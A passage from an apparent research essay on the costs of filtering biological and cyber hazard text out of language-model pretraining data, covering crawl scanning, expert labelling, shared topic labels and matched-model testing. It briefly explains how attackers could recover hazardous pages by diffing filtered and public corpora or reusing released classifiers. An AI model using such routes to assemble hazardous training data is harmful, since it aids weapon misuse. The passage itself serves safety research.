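Starting from raw web pages is much harder. Common Crawl's monthly crawl for April 2024 contains 2.7 billion pages and 386 tebibytes of uncompressed HTML. Hugging Face got only about 200 billion tokens of usable text from an older crawl, so collecting 500 billion tokens would take two or three crawls. The company says text extraction, which separates an article from menus and advertisements, was one of its most costly steps. It suggests that teams with less money use the text Common Crawl has already extracted, though models trained on this text did worse in its tests. An academic group that only wants to study hazard filtering has no reason to repeat this work.

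Salaries usually cost more than GPUs. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project had four contributors and lasted about four months. If each contributor worked on it half the time, and a month of a researcher's time costs $10,000 including overheads, salaries would come to $80,000. An efficient scan of 500 billion tokens would add $1,000. Free software reduces the work. Hugging Face has published its exact scripts and the library it used to spread processing over thousands of CPU cores.

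At the same assumed salary, two weeks of a researcher's time costs $5,000. Replacing the slow scan with the efficient one saves about $16,000 per trillion tokens, so if the change takes two weeks, it pays for itself above roughly 300 billion tokens. For ten billion tokens, it makes more sense to let the slow program run overnight. A group with free GPU time may decide differently, because it pays for the researcher but not for the GPUs. Academics also get little visible reward for this kind of engineering. Hao and colleagues classed only 1.5% of the papers they examined as toolkit or infrastructure contributions.

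Expert knowledge can be the largest expense. WMDP cost $200,000 to build, which would pay for an efficient scan of 100 trillion tokens. That sum covered both questions and papers for several hazards, so labels for one hazard should cost less. At the rate assumed earlier for audits, experts would label 1,000 documents for about $8,300 and 10,000 for $83,000. A language model can label most of the examples, but the group still needs people who know the hazard well enough to recognise the model's mistakes.

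Reusing earlier labels avoids this expense, but access to them is restricted. Researchers must register to download the hazard-related biology papers. The WMDP team hasn't published the keywords it used to separate hazardous from general biology, or which papers supplied which benchmark questions. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but held back the documents their filters removed. These precautions don't cost a new group much money, but they take time, and the group may have to repeat work others have done.

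### Sharing labels without making an index

Every group that downloads the same public corpus has to scan the same pages. If one group published its results, the others could filter with almost no compute. *Essential-Web v1.0* does this for general topics. Essential AI says the roughly 90,000 GPU-hours are needed only once and that the community will recover them by reusing the labels. It estimates that a researcher can write a query for good chemistry pages, for example, in under 15 minutes.

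Essential AI tested how much computation its shared labels could save in building a mathematics dataset. FineMath, a public mathematics dataset, was built by running a classifier with 118 million parameters on 7.1 billion documents. Essential AI ran the same classifier on only the 116 million documents that its labels placed under mathematics, which cut the classifier's work by over 98%. The loss of quality was moderate. A model that Essential AI trained on FineMath answered 26.4% of questions correctly on a test of school mathematics, compared with 22.4% for a model trained on its own dataset. On a harder test, the scores were 11.7% and 11.5%.

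Scanning 7.1 billion documents would take about 2,800 GPU-hours at the speed of Hugging Face's classifier, which is about the same size as FineMath's. Essential AI's original scan took about 30 times as many GPU-hours, so about 30 groups would have to use its labels instead of running their own scans before the labels had saved as much compute as they took to produce.

For cyber text, the topic labels could replace a blocklist. The codes for computer science and software engineering cover about 7.6% of the collection and include 97% of the pages from 30 programming websites. If those documents are average in length, an efficient scan of them would cost about $3,600, compared with $47,000 for all 24 trillion tokens. Recall on hacking text could be well below 97%, because a discussion of intrusion methods on a general forum or a news report with technical details might carry a different code.

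Publishing hazard labels would save even more, but a list of several million hazardous web pages would also give attackers the fine-tuning data that O'Brien and colleagues expect to be hard to collect. Simple queries on Essential AI's labels produced a medical dataset that beat the best comparable public one by 8.6%, which suggests that such a list could work well.

Publishing a filtered corpus can reveal the same list if the unfiltered version is public, because anyone can compare the two and recover every document the filter removed. DCLM, from which O'Brien and colleagues drew most of their text, is public, so publishing a filtered copy of it would expose the removed pages. False positives hide the hazardous pages to some extent, since only about 11% of what the blocklist flagged was hazard-related. But a small classifier could sort through the 35 million flagged pages for roughly $170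 in GPU time.

Withholding the labels is of limited use if the classifier is available. An attacker can pay for an efficient scan as easily as a university can, and can use it to collect hazardous documents rather than remove them. Publishing the classifier therefore saves an attacker nearly as much as publishing the labels. Making filtering more affordable for academics also makes this misuse more affordable.

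It isn't clear how much harm sharing the labels would do. The pages are already public, and a determined person can find many of them with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting dangerous text relates to the damage training on it can do. For proxy knowledge, sharing labels with other researchers seems worth the small risk. For text that would help someone make a weapon, a group has good reason to share its labels only with people it has vetted, much as WMDP requires registration.

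Alternatively, an organisation that publishes large corpora could remove the hazardous text before the first release. No unfiltered version of the corpus would then be available for comparison, although many of the pages would remain in Common Crawl. One scan would serve every group that downloads the corpus, so most of them would not need their own filter. But outsiders could not check what the filter missed or deleted by mistake unless the organisation gave auditors access to the removed text.

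Restricted labels may also conflict with the terms of free computing time. According to Granted AI, NAIRR projects have to produce open, publishable results and make their products publicly available. A group should ask before it applies whether a list of hazardous documents counts as a product.

### The cost of testing a filter

The best objection to calling filtering affordable is that testing whether it worked costs far more than the filtering itself. Researchers usually test it by training two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered. A group can audit the text that passed the filter for a few thousand dollars, but the audit doesn't show what a model will learn from the hazardous pages that remain.

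Training a matched pair of models like those of O'Brien and colleagues would take over 31,000 GPU-hours and cost about $109,000, roughly a hundred times as much as an efficient scan of their main corpus. The basic British compute allocation would cover the filtering many times over, but not even one of the two training runs. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models under a compute contract worth $476,000.

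The gap between training and filtering costs widens with model size. At 20 tokens per parameter and 40% utilisation, training a pair of models with 30 billion parameters each would take about 150,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000, while scanning their 600 billion training tokens would cost about $1,200. O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of model size among the main questions for future work, since developers could use the trend to estimate how well filtering will work on more capable models. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another group that works on AI safety, have wanted to study this, but a shortage of compute has held them back. Even specialists who have built an efficient filter can therefore lack the compute to test how well it works at scale.

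Small test models are much cheaper. Hugging Face trained 192 models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens each to compare web crawls from different years. Together they took over 60,000 H100-hours, ten times as many as its classifier scan, but each model took only about 310, or $1,100. A group with four H100s could train a matched pair in about a week. However, a small model may perform so poorly on virology even without filtering that filtering can't make it much worse. Partly for this reason, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the standard biology test. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their proxy to avoid this problem.

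Developers who test datasets often save compute by training an existing model on the new text only for a short final phase. Essential AI trained its 2.3-billion-parameter test models on 320 billion general tokens once, then on 80 billion tokens of each dataset it compared. At 40% utilisation, the short phase takes about 780 GPU-hours for a model of this size, while training from the beginning would take 3,900. This method can test whether a dataset adds useful knowledge, but not whether a filter keeps knowledge out, because the model may already have learned the hazardous material in the first phase. Rathi and Radford's filter lost most of its benefit when it started late in training.

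A group can halve the compute needed for a matched comparison if someone else has already trained the unfiltered model. EleutherAI has published its baseline model and the two corpora it was trained on, so another group could filter those corpora in a new way, train one model with the same settings and compare it with the published one. The group would still need about 15,600 GPU-hours. That is too much for four H100s, which would take over five months, but a larger national allocation could cover it.
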